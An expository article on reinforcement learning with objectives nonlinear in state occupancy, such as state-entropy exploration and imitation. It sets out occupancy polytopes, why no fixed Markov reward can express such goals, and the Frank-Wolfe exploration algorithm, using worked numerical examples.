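# Reinforcement learning with objectives nonlinear in state occupancy

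## What is an occupancy measure, and which goals are nonlinear in it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Usually, a designer supplies a reward, a number that arrives after every action, and the agent learns to make the sum of these numbers as large as possible. This works well for many tasks but poorly for others, such as making a cleaning robot visit every part of a building equally often or a driving program reproduce a human driver's habits. In these tasks, the value of visiting a place depends on how the agent spends the rest of its time.

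These goals are functions of the occupancy measure, the share of time an agent spends in each situation. The sum of rewards is a linear function of it, but how evenly the agent visits situations and how closely it resembles a driver are nonlinear functions. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that such objectives are old in control theory and operations research. Much of the current work builds on *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, in which Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) asked what an agent could usefully learn without a reward signal.

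### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution d₀ over starting states, a reward r(s, a), and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the agent observes the state, picks an action, and collects the reward, and then the environment moves to the next state.

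A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent chooses action a in state s. It is deterministic if the agent always chooses the same action in a given state, and stochastic if the choice is random. Both kinds are stationary, meaning that π does not change with time. More elaborate policies may depend on the whole history.

The agent's score is the return. Usually a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead:

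J(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

E is the expected value over the randomness of the policy and the environment. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to one; with γ = 0.9 they are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. An alternative is the undiscounted long-run average reward per step.

### From rewards to visits

The discounted occupancy measure replaces the reward in that formula with a count of visits:

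d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed from t = 0

This form is in current use, for instance in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret it by supposing that the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. Then d(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a on the final step. Summing d(s, a) over the actions gives the state occupancy d(s).

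The average occupancy measure is the limit, as T grows, of the expected fraction of the first T steps that the agent spends on each state-action pair. In a finite environment, this limit exists for every stationary policy. If the policy changes over time, the fraction can oscillate without converging.

The link to the return takes three lines of algebra. The expected reward at time t is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) · r(s, a). Put this into the definition of J and swap the sum over time with the sum over pairs, which is legitimate because the rewards are bounded and the discount makes the series converge. Then collect everything that multiplies r(s, a). It is exactly d(s, a), so

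J(π) = Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) · d(s, a), or r · d for short.

The same identity holds for the average version. Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2021) stress in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning* that the return is linear in d but not in the policy.

A small environment makes this concrete. The agent begins in a start state and chooses once, left or right. Left leads to room L and right to room R, and there is no way out of either. The discount is 0.9. At t = 0 the agent is certainly in the start state, which gives that state a share of 0.1. All later steps together weigh 0.9, and the agent spends them in L with probability p, the chance of going left. For start, L and R in that order,

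d = (0.1, 0.9p, 0.9(1 − p)).

These are expected shares, since the agent visits only one of the rooms on any one run. If the reward is 1 in L and 0 everywhere else, the return is 0.9p, which is linear in p.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, and Hazan and colleagues both write the discounted sum as starting from t = 1. Read literally, that sum would give the start state of the fork a share of zero, and the shares would add up to 0.9 instead of 1. The constraints that both papers state need the sum to start from t = 0.

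### The polytope of possible behaviour

Not every distribution over states is achievable. In the fork nobody can spend a third of the time in each state, because the start state takes 0.1 whatever the agent does. The achievable occupancy measures are exactly the nonnegative solutions of a set of linear equations, the flow constraints, one for each state s:

Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · d₀(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′)

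The left side is the time spent in s. The right side adds the weight of starting in s to the discounted time that flows in from the states that lead to s. Milosevic and Scherf derive the equation by splitting the first step off the sum. Every later visit to s follows a visit to some state one step earlier, so shifting the time index by one factors out γ and leaves an expression in d. For room L, let x be its share. Time flows in from the start state through "left" and from L itself, so x = 0.9 · (0.1p + x), which gives x = 0.9p, as before. Adding up the constraints over all states also shows that the shares sum to one. In the average case, the starting term and the γ disappear, and we have to require separately that the shares sum to one.

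Linear equations and inequalities define a polytope, a body with flat faces. For the fork, this polytope is the line segment from (0.1, 0.9, 0) to (0.1, 0, 0.9).

Going back from an occupancy measure to a policy is a matter of division:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ_a′ d(s, a′)

In the fork, the pair (start, left) has occupancy 0.1p, and dividing by the start state's occupancy of 0.1 recovers p. The ratio is undefined in states the agent never visits, so any action can be chosen there; Zahavy and colleagues choose uniformly. If d comes from a policy with memory, the formula still gives a stationary policy with the same d, a textbook result that Hazan and colleagues rely on. So for any objective that depends on d alone, searching the polytope is equivalent to searching all policies, and policies with memory do no better than stationary ones.

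A mixture policy draws one of several policies at the start of an episode and follows it throughout, so its occupancy measure is the weighted average of theirs. This is easy to confuse with averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state, which can give a different occupancy measure. For example, suppose the root of a tree leads to u or v, u leads to A or B, and v leads to B or C. One policy goes to u with probability 1/3 and always continues to A, while from v it chooses B or C with equal probability. Its mirror image goes to v with probability 1/3 and always continues to C, while from u it chooses A or B with equal probability. Both policies, and therefore any mixture of them, reach A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. But a policy that averages their action probabilities reaches A and C with probability 3/8 each and B with probability 1/4. Hazan and colleagues use a six-state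 environment of this sort to prove that entropy, a measure of evenness, is not a concave function of the policy, even though it is a concave function of the occupancy measure d.

### Corners, domes and bowls

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises r · d over the polytope. This is a linear program because the objective and the constraints are both linear. Return is therefore highest at a corner of the polytope, or along a whole edge or face if several corners tie.

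The corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves in both directions. If the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy lay strictly between two others, the policies that produce those two could never take any other action in a state that the deterministic policy visits, so all three measures would coincide. Conversely, every corner is the unique maximum for some reward, and every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy measure. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has the same correspondence for the average-cost case.

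A utility F is concave if, for any two occupancy measures d and d′ and any weight α between 0 and 1,

F(αd + (1 − α)d′) ≥ αF(d) + (1 − α)F(d′).

The graph of a concave function F is shaped like a dome, and a line segment between two points on the graph never passes above it. The graph of a convex function is shaped like a bowl, and the segment never passes below it. A linear function is both concave and convex. Over a polytope, a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, but a concave function can reach its maximum anywhere, including the interior. Concave functions are also convenient to maximize, because any local maximum over the polytope is a global maximum.

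In the fork, the state entropy is −Σ_s d(s) log d(s), measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is highest at p = 1/2, a fair coin toss, where it reaches 0.949 nats. At the two corners, p = 0 and p = 1, the policy is deterministic and the entropy is only 0.325 nats.

### A catalogue of goals

State entropy is the usual formula for pure exploration:

F(d) = −Σ_s d(s) log d(s)

State entropy is largest when the agent spends equal time in all states, or as close to equal as is possible within the polytope. One can also take the entropy over state-action pairs, though Geist and colleagues doubt that this makes as much sense for exploration, where the goal is to visit all the states and the actions are incidental. The choice can change which policies are optimal. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and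 colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions. State entropy is zero under every policy, while state-action entropy is highest for the policy that picks each action half the time.

A harsher variant from Hazan and colleagues minimises Σ_s Q(s) log(1/d(s)) for a target distribution Q. If Q is uniform and the agent never visits some state, this sum is infinite. In the fork, always going to R makes the sum infinite but only lowers the entropy to 0.325. When states are described by numerical features, Zhang and colleagues suggest maximising the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which rewards coverage of the least explored direction. This objective is also concave in d.

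Imitation compares d with the occupancy measure d_E of an expert. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise:

F(d) = −KL(d ‖ d_E) = −Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) log( d(s, a) / d_E(s, a) )

The squared distance ‖d − d_E‖² works similarly. Suppose the expert in the fork goes left 70 per cent of the time. Over states, the squared distance is then 1.62 · (p − 0.7)², a convex function whose minimum, at p = 0.7, lies strictly between the corners. Geist and colleagues observe that many imitation methods minimise some divergence of this family. They also note that an imitator usually knows d_E only through samples of the expert's behaviour, whereas a designer who wants to match a chosen state distribution can write the target down.

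To discourage concentration in a few places, one can penalise the most-visited state:

F(d) = −max_s d(s)

The closest objective in Zahavy and colleagues' catalogue is one used for imitation, the largest gap between d and d_E in any coordinate. Replacing d_E with zeros and considering only states gives the most-visited state's share of the occupancy. On the fork, the utility, which is minus this share, is −0.9 at the corners and −0.45 at p = 1/2. Two linear pieces of F meet at this maximum, so F has no gradient there, which is a problem for methods that need one.

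Constraints are a borderline case. The usual form maximises r · d subject to c · d ≤ C, where c(s, a) is a cost and C is a budget. The objective and constraint are both linear in d, so the problem is still a linear program. However, the constraint cuts the polytope and creates new corners, which need not correspond to deterministic policies. Suppose room L gives reward 1 and has cost 1, and the budget is 0.45. The agent may then go left at most half the time, so p = 1/2 is optimal. The relaxed version in Zhang and colleagues moves the constraint into the objective, F(d) = r · d − β · h(c · d − C), where h is a convex penalty such as a logarithmic barrier. This makes F concave but no longer linear.

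The last of the main goals combines several returns, one for each of K rewards:

F(d) = g(r₁ · d, …, r_K · d)

If g is concave, so is F, because each return is linear in d. If g is the minimum, the goal is fairness. In the fork, with one reward for time in L and another for time in R, F is 0.9 · min(p, 1 − p), which again peaks at p = 1/2.

Mixtures of these are common, such as r · d plus a multiple of the state entropy. For offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset, Geist and colleagues also propose maximising r · d minus a penalty for visiting states unlike those in the data. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried it in that form.

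### Three names, two signs

The field has no settled name. The terms "convex reinforcement learning" (or "convex MDP"), "concave-utility reinforcement learning" and "general-utility reinforcement learning" overlap heavily in meaning, and some papers maximise where others minimise.

| Work | Name | Direction | Condition on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahavy and colleagues | convex MDP | minimise | convex |
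| Geist and colleagues | concave-utility RL | maximise | concave |
| Zhang and colleagues | general utilities | maximise | concave |
| Bagatella and colleagues | general utilities | maximise | differentiable |
| Milosevic and Scherf | nonlinear MDP | maximise | continuously differentiable |

If F is a utility to maximise, then f = −F is the same objective written as a cost to minimise. F is concave exactly when f is convex, so "convex" and "concave-utility" refer to the same problems. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) note this in a footnote in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, and explain that they use "convex" mainly as a contrast to "linear".

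The term "general utility" is used more loosely. Zhang and colleagues restrict it to concave functions, but recent work also applies it to nonconcave ones. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) minimise f(d), with the standard problem (linear f) and convex reinforcement learning (convex f) as special cases.

Formulas need checking before anyone copies them between papers. Zhang and colleagues print the imitation objective as a divergence to maximise, without the needed minus sign. They also omit the factor (1 − γ) from the occupancy measure, so its entries sum to 10 when γ = 0.9.

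### Why the Bellman equation fails

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rest on the Bellman equation. Write q(s, a) for the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Then

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} P(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s′) · q(s′, a′).

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Because rewards add up, the value of the future from the next state s′ doesn't depend on what the agent has collected so far or what it might have done on other branches. Dynamic programming can therefore work backwards, improving the decision in each state separately.

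State entropy does not split up in this way. A little extra time in room L changes the entropy at a rate of −log d(L) − 1 per unit. If the policy goes left a tenth of the time, d(L) is 0.09 and the rate is about 1.41. If it goes left nine times in ten, d(L) is 0.81 and the rate is about −0.79. L therefore has no fixed value, because its worth depends on how often the policy chooses to go left before reaching it, even though everything that can happen after entering the room stays the same. Zhang and colleagues make the strong claim that the value function is not even well defined for general utilities, and that methods for estimating it, such as Q-learning, lose their justification. The standard formula for the gradient of the return no longer applies either, since its proof also uses additivity.

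An objective can be nonlinear in d and still have a Bellman equation. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, for example, adds a bonus to the reward for randomness in the choice of action. Bagatella and colleagues class it as convex reinforcement learning because the bonus is nonlinear in d. But the bonus at a state depends only on the action probabilities there, so one can compute the value of the future from that state without knowing how often the agent reaches it, and a modified Bellman equation still holds. State entropy, by contrast, depends on how often the agent visits each state, which in turn depends on its decisions in all the other states.

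The flow constraints do not depend on the objective, so maximising a concave F over the polytope is still a convex optimisation problem. If the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, a general-purpose solver can maximise F directly, and the division formula then converts the solution into a policy. Hazan and colleagues name two practical obstacles: the state space may be as large as that of chess or Go, or the transition probabilities may be unknown. In either case, the agent usually has to represent its policy with something like a neural network, and the problem is no longer concave in the network's parameters.

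## Why can no fixed reward express these goals?

The Bellman equation fails for state entropy and similar goals, but there might be a way around the problem. Perhaps a designer could find an ordinary reward whose optimal policies happen to be the ones that maximise entropy or match the expert, and then run a standard algorithm on it. This would have to be a fixed Markov reward r(s, a), which depends only on the current state and action and never changes. Whether such a reward exists depends on what it means for a reward to "express" a utility F. The literature uses three meanings:

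- Same optimal set: the policies that maximise the return are exactly those that maximise F.
- Unique target: one policy that the designer has in mind is the only one that maximises the return.
- Same ranking: of any two policies, the one with the higher F has the higher return, and policies that tie on F also tie on return.

A reward that ranks policies the same way as the objective F also has the same set of optimal policies. Even when no reward can match F's ranking or its optimal set, there may be a reward whose only optimal policy is one of F's. That can be enough, because F may have many optimal policies and the designer may need only one of them.

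### Lemma 1

Zahavy and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that, for some environment and convex cost f, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal occupancy measures as f. The proof has two steps.

Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, because the return is highest at a corner of the occupancy polytope. The Bellman equation leads to the same conclusion. A policy is optimal if, in each state, it takes an action with the highest value under optimal play. If several actions tie, the agent can take any of them, so it never needs to randomise.

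The second step is to show that some goals have no deterministic optimum. Zahavy and colleagues give entropy as their example but don't name an environment. The fork is a suitable one because its state entropy is highest only at p = 1/2, so no deterministic policy maximises it. Every fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so its set of optimal policies can't equal the set of entropy-maximising policies.

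No deterministic policy maximises entropy over state-action pairs, the version in their paper, if the agent can reach at least one state with a choice of actions, as it can in almost any environment. Suppose a deterministic policy visits a state that offers two actions. It never takes one of them, so that state-action pair has occupancy zero. Now suppose we shift a small weight ε to a policy that does take that action there. Because −x log x has infinite slope at zero, the unused pair adds entropy of order ε log(1/ε), while the pairs already in use change the total only by order ε. The entropy therefore rises for small enough ε.

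### The tie at the optimum

A fixed reward on the fork consists of four numbers, one for each choice at the start and one for each room. The return is

J(p) = 0.1 · [p · r(start, left) + (1 − p) · r(start, right)] + 0.9 · [p · r(L) + (1 − p) · r(R)].

This is a straight line in p. If it slopes upwards, always going left is the only optimal policy, and if it slopes downwards, always going right is. If it is flat, every p is optimal. A reward can therefore make p = 1/2 optimal only by making every p optimal, so no fixed reward expresses state entropy on the fork in any of the three senses of "express".

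Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help. The fork has only two possible trajectories, and whatever their scores, the expected score is p times the first plus (1 − p) times the second, which is again a straight line in p. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) proves a related limit. Suppose the goal is for some trajectory to occur with probability at least one half, and any higher probability is no better. In some environments, no function from trajectories to numbers has an expected value that ranks policies this way.

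The most promising candidate for a fixed reward is the gradient of F at the optimum, since it measures how F changes when an agent that already behaves optimally spends a little more time in each state. For state entropy, its entries are −log d(s) − 1. At p = 1/2, this gives 1.303 for the start state and −0.201 for each room. With these rewards, every value of p gives the same return, −0.051.

The same holds in general. Let d* maximise a concave, differentiable F. Moving from d* towards any other occupancy measure d can't increase F, so ∇F(d*) · (d − d*) ≤ 0. This means d* is optimal for the fixed reward ∇F(d*). But if d* isn't a corner, it lies in the interior of an edge, a larger face or the whole polytope. A linear function that peaks in the interior of a face is constant on that face, so the deterministic policies at the face's corners are optimal for this reward too. Zahavy and colleagues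 also conclude, by a different argument, that even a solver that returned the best possible reward could not, in general, use it to recover the best policy.

In imitation, the gradient of the objective at the optimum can be useless as a reward. If the agent can match the expert exactly, then at the match the gradient of −‖d − d_E‖² is zero everywhere, and the gradient of −KL(d ‖ d_E) is −1 on every state-action pair the expert uses. If the expert uses every pair, both rewards are constant, so every policy gets the same return and the rewards contain no information about the expert.

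Ties are also easily broken. If an estimation error raises the reward in room L by 0.01, always going left becomes the only optimal policy, and state entropy falls from its highest value to its lowest. A later section explains how a game in which the reward keeps changing avoids this problem.

### A deterministic optimum is not enough

Fixed rewards failed to express the earlier goals because those goals require randomness, but they also fail for some goals that have a deterministic optimum. For example, in a world with two states, A and B, each with the actions "stay" and "switch", the goal might be to maximize the entropy of the long-run average state occupancy. An agent that always switches spends half its time in each state and reaches the maximum, log 2 or about 0.693 nats. A reward of 1 for switching and 0 for staying makes this policy the unique optimum.

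Always switching is only one of the policies that maximise entropy. Let x be the probability of switching in A and y the probability of switching in B. If x and y are not both zero, the agent spends a share y/(x + y) of its time in A. Every policy with x = y > 0 is therefore optimal, including one that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to switch.

The flow constraints require as many switches out of A as out of B, so the polytope is a triangle whose corners are always switching, settling in A and settling in B. The occupancy measures that divide the time evenly form a line from the switching corner to the middle of the opposite side. A linear function on a triangle is maximal at one corner, along one side, or everywhere. A fixed reward that makes all the even policies optimal must therefore make every policy optimal, including staying in A forever, which has zero entropy. So no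 fixed reward has the same optimal set as state entropy here, and none gives the same ranking.

A fixed reward can make a target its unique optimum only if the target's occupancy measure is a corner of the set of achievable occupancy measures. So if no deterministic policy is optimal for the goal, no fixed reward can single out the target. A fixed reward can fail to express the goal in the other two senses even when a deterministic policy is optimal.

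This matters more in some environments than in others. If we discount the stay-or-switch world at 0.9 and start the agent in A, always switching gives the two states shares of 0.526 and 0.474. No deterministic policy splits the time evenly any longer, but the agent can do so by always leaving A and leaving B with probability 8/9. Still, always switching falls only about 0.0014 nats short of the maximum entropy, compared with 0.62 for the best deterministic policy on the fork. A designer who only wants good exploration could ignore the first loss but not the second.

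### Other reasons to randomise

Conversely, a stochastic optimum doesn't prove that the goal is nonlinear in occupancy, because it can also arise when the agent can't see which state it is in. Suppose the agent starts in one of two identical-looking rooms with equal probability. One room has its exit on the left and the other on the right, and a wrong guess leaves the agent where it is. Every step outside earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

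An agent without memory that always goes left has a return of 0.45, because half the time it never gets out. If it instead tosses a coin at each step, its return rises to 0.818. An agent that can remember its first attempt gets 0.855 by trying left and then right, and one that could tell the rooms apart would get 0.9. The last two need no randomness. In all four cases, the reward is fixed and the return is linear in d. The coin helps only because an agent without memory must behave the same way in both rooms, so it can't reach the best corner of the polytope.

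Opponents are another reason to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player facing someone who exploits patterns should choose each throw a third of the time, whereas against an opponent with fixed habits, some single throw is always a best reply. If the player's objective is the worst expected payoff over the opponent's three throws, it is the minimum of three linear functions, which is concave. The objective is then nonlinear because the opponent responds to the player's strategy, even though the payoffs are fixed.

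### Which sets of policies can a reward pick out?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate a general condition on optimal sets. For each state s, let o(s) be a nonempty set of allowed actions. A set of policies is the optimal set of some fixed reward exactly when, for some choice of o, it consists of all the policies that use only allowed actions. Given o, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest makes these policies optimal. Conversely, given a fixed reward, o(s) is the set of actions with the highest value under optimal play. Skalse and Abate leave out one qualification: a policy that never reaches some state loses no return by choosing a bad action there, so it is still optimal.

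It follows that an agent can follow one optimal policy in some states and another elsewhere, or choose between them at random in every state, and still act optimally. Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often uses all three throws, so a reward that makes this policy optimal makes every other way of playing optimal too.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows similar failures among deterministic policies alone. A designer might specify a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a given length. For each of these, the paper proves that some combination of task and environment admits no fixed reward. In one example with two states and two actions, the acceptable policies are the two that take action 1 in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both policies optimal also makes both actions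 optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal too. The same reasoning applies to a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it never changes direction.

A fixed reward can express more tasks if acceptable policies may have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. In the two-state example, suppose the only unacceptable policy is the one that takes action 2 in both states. No reward makes exactly the other three policies optimal, but a reward that is lower for action 2 in each state gives the unacceptable policy the lowest return.

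Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time test for whether a suitable reward exists for a set of acceptable policies. It computes the occupancy measures of these policies and of every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. A linear program then searches for a reward that gives the acceptable policies equal returns and maximizes the margin by which they beat the neighbouring policies. If the largest possible margin is zero, no suitable reward exists. The researchers applied the test to 200 random sets of policies for each setting they tried, in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Expressible sets became rarer as the acceptable policies differed more from one another, though the researchers caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

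This framework covers only deterministic policies, which makes it a poor guide to state entropy. On the fork, those policies are p = 0 and p = 1, which have equal entropy. A reward of zero also ranks them equally, so by this standard a fixed reward expresses the goal, even though the policy that maximises entropy is left out.

Another of their theorems shows that, even if a designer settles for a unique target, a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Suppose, for example, that someone swaps the effects of the two actions in the stay-or-switch world. The reward for "switch" now rewards the agent for staying where it is, while the entropy formula still describes the goal correctly.

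### Several rewards and whole rankings

Several rewards together may express a goal that no single reward can. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) gives the agent a list of rewards r_i and a minimum return c_i for each. The acceptable policies must be exactly those that meet every minimum. A policy with occupancy d meets them all when its smallest margin, min_i (r_i · d − c_i), is at least zero, and this margin is a concave function of d.

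The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. For finite sets of policies, one reward and one threshold can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups' occupancy measures don't intersect. Several rewards suffice exactly when no unacceptable occupancy measure is in the convex hull of the acceptable ones.

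If p = 1/2 is acceptable on the fork but p = 0 and p = 1 are not, no single reward can express the goal, because 1/2 lies between 0 and 1. Two rewards can express it by requiring a share of at least 0.45 for each room. But if the agent may always go left or always go right and may not toss a coin, no number of rewards is enough. If the policies at both ends of a line meet every threshold, the policy in the middle does too.

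The second problem doesn't arise for deterministic policies, because their occupancy measures are corners, and a corner can't lie inside the hull of other points. Miura concludes that several rewards can separate any finite sets of acceptable and unacceptable deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. In the example of taking action 1 in exactly one state, two rewards do this by setting a lower and an upper limit on the use of action 2.

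Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard, which requires a fixed reward to rank every pair of policies as the original objective does. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the suboptimal policies that training might produce. This is a good reason to care about the ranking among plausible policies, but it doesn't justify requiring agreement on pairs of very bad ones. Skalse and Abate don't establish how much an agent would lose by pursuing the closest fixed reward instead.

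By their standard, if a fixed reward can express a goal built from several returns, meaning that it ranks policies as the goal does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Fairness on the fork peaks at p = 1/2, but a weighted sum of the two returns is linear in p, so it cannot peak there. Apart from degenerate cases, they also rule out strict priorities among rewards, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one return once a different return has reached a required minimum.

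Skalse and Abate define fairness by comparing expected returns, so their objective depends only on the occupancy d, and remembering past rewards doesn't help the agent. On the fork, the optimal policy is stationary but random. They suggest that no fixed reward can express fairness because the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected, but that can't be the reason under their definition.

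A fixed reward can rank policies the same way as some nonlinear utilities. If the returns are positive, log(r · d) is concave and nonlinear in d but ranks policies exactly as r does. In general, a fixed reward ranks policies as F does when F is a strictly increasing function of some linear function of d. Suppose the expert on the fork always goes left. The squared distance from this expert falls steadily as p rises, so a reward of 1 in room L produces the same ranking.

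Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives by the rankings that each can produce across all finite environments. They find that arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure are exactly as expressive as arbitrary functions of several expected returns. With one reward for each transition (a state, an action and a next state), the list of returns is the occupancy measure itself. Ten states and four actions would require 400 rewards. They suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable in general, but this concerns arbitrary functions, and concave ones are much easier to optimise.

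### Entropy and KL bonuses

Practitioners obtain stochastic policies by adding a policy-dependent bonus to an ordinary reward. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent receives an extra −α log π(a | s) for taking action a in state s, where α > 0 sets the bonus's weight. A KL bonus of −α log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) instead penalises departures from a reference policy π₀. On the fork, the entropy bonus alone makes p = 1/2 the unique optimum.

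But neither bonus is a fixed reward. The payment for going left is −α log p, which shrinks as the agent goes left more often. To write the total entropy bonus in terms of occupancy, replace π(a | s) with the ratio that recovers a policy from d:

B(d) = −α · Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) · log( d(s, a) / Σ_a′ d(s, a′) )

This is concave but not linear in d. The KL bonus is the same expression plus α · Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) · log π₀(a | s), which is linear, so it amounts to an entropy bonus plus the fixed reward α log π₀(a | s). An agent trained with either bonus is already maximising a nonlinear function of its occupancy measure, and the nonlinear part breaks the tie on the fork.

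The bonuses do help a designer who wants a unique target. Let π₀ be any policy that gives every action some probability. With a KL bonus and no other reward, copying π₀ gives a return of zero and departing from it in any visited state makes the return negative, so π₀ is the unique optimum. This works even for stochastic policies that no fixed reward can single out. However, the designer has to know the target's action probabilities in advance, and when the goal is to maximise state entropy, those probabilities are what the designer is trying to find.

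Random action is also not a reliable substitute for even coverage. Suppose the fork's start state has three doors, two leading to L and one to R. An action-entropy bonus favours using each door a third of the time, which sends the agent to L twice as often as to R and gives a state entropy of 0.898 nats, compared with 0.949 for an even split. In the stay-or-switch world, always switching and always staying both have zero action entropy, so the bonus is the same for both, even though always switching has the highest possible state entropy and always staying has zero.

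## How is the entropy of visited states maximised?

No fixed reward makes an agent divide its time evenly on the fork, but a reward that changes with the agent's behaviour can. The simplest rule for changing it comes from the Frank-Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for solving quadratic programs. Hazan and colleagues based their exploration algorithm on this method, and later papers still use that algorithm as a baseline.

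### The Frank-Wolfe method

The method maximises a concave, differentiable function F over a polytope. Each round has three steps:

1. Linearise the objective. Near the current point d_k, F(d) is approximately F(d_k) + ∇F(d_k) · (d − d_k).
2. Solve the linear problem. Find the point v_k in the polytope that maximises ∇F(d_k) · v. Some corner always does.
3. Move part of the way: d_{k+1} = (1 − η_k) · d_k + η_k · v_k, where the step size η_k is between 0 and 1.

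When the polytope is the set of occupancy measures, step 2 is ordinary reinforcement learning with the gradient ∇F(d_k) as the reward. Step 3 needs no new computation, because a mixture policy that follows the new policy with probability η_k has the occupancy measure d_{k+1}.

The table shows the method on the fork with the common step size 2/(k + 2), for an agent that starts by always going left. The reward for a room is −log d(s) − 1, so the less-visited room has the higher reward.

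| Round k | Current p | State entropy | Room with higher reward | Step | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.325 | R | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.325 | L | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.898 | R | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.898 | L | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0.931 | R | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 0.931 | L | 2/7 | 4/7 |

At p = 4/7 the entropy is 0.940 nats, against a maximum of 0.949. The planner returns only "always left" or "always right", so the improvement comes entirely from the mixture weights. If the step size were always 1, the agent would swap rooms every round and never improve.

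### The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues

The algorithm assumes two subroutines, or oracles, that may each make a small error. The density oracle estimates the state occupancy of a given policy to within ε₀ in every state. The planning oracle takes a reward and returns a stationary policy whose return is within ε₁ of the best possible. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy π₀, gives it weight 1, and repeats four steps for T rounds:

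- Ask the density oracle for an estimate d̂ of the current mixture's occupancy.
- Set the reward for each state s to the corresponding entry of ∇F(d̂).
- Ask the planning oracle for a policy that is nearly optimal for this reward.
- Add that policy to the mixture with weight η, and multiply all the older weights by 1 − η.

The output is the final mixture. Unlike in the table, the step size η is constant.

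The convergence theorem requires F to be concave and smooth. Smoothness with constant β means that if no entry of d changes by more than x, no entry of the gradient changes by more than βx. There must also be a bound B on the size of the gradient's entries. For a target error ε, Hazan and colleagues set ε₁ = 0.1ε and both ε₀ and η to 0.1ε/β. They prove that the mixture's utility is within ε of the maximum after

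T ≥ (10β/ε) · log(10B/ε)

rounds. For a given β and B, this number doesn't depend on how many states there are.

The proof follows the gap between the best utility F(d*) and the mixture's utility. Because the planner's policy is nearly optimal for the current reward, it earns almost as much of that reward as d* does. Concavity guarantees that moving towards d* would gain at least the whole gap if the linear approximation were exact, so a step of size η closes at least a fraction η of the gap, minus the errors. The curvature of F costs at most η²β per round. Adding everything up gives

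gap after T rounds ≤ B · e^(−ηT) + ηβ + 2βε₀ + ε₁.

With the settings above, the four terms are 0.1ε, 0.1ε, 0.2ε and 0.1ε. Their sum is 0.5ε, which is below the allowed ε. The term ηβ arises because the step size is constant. On the fork with η = 0.1, p falls from 1 to about 0.48 in seven rounds and then keeps crossing 1/2, eventually alternating between 0.474 and 0.526.

### Why entropy needs smoothing

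Entropy doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. When the agent always goes left, d(R) is zero and the reward for room R, −log d(R) − 1, is infinite. This does no harm on the fork, because the planner only has to pick the better room. In a larger environment, several unvisited states would all have infinite reward, and the planner couldn't compare one that is easy to reach with one that the agent reaches once in a million attempts. A tiny error in a density estimate near zero would also change the reward enormously.

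Hazan and colleagues therefore add a small constant σ inside the logarithm:

H_σ(d) = −Σ_s d(s) · log(d(s) + σ)

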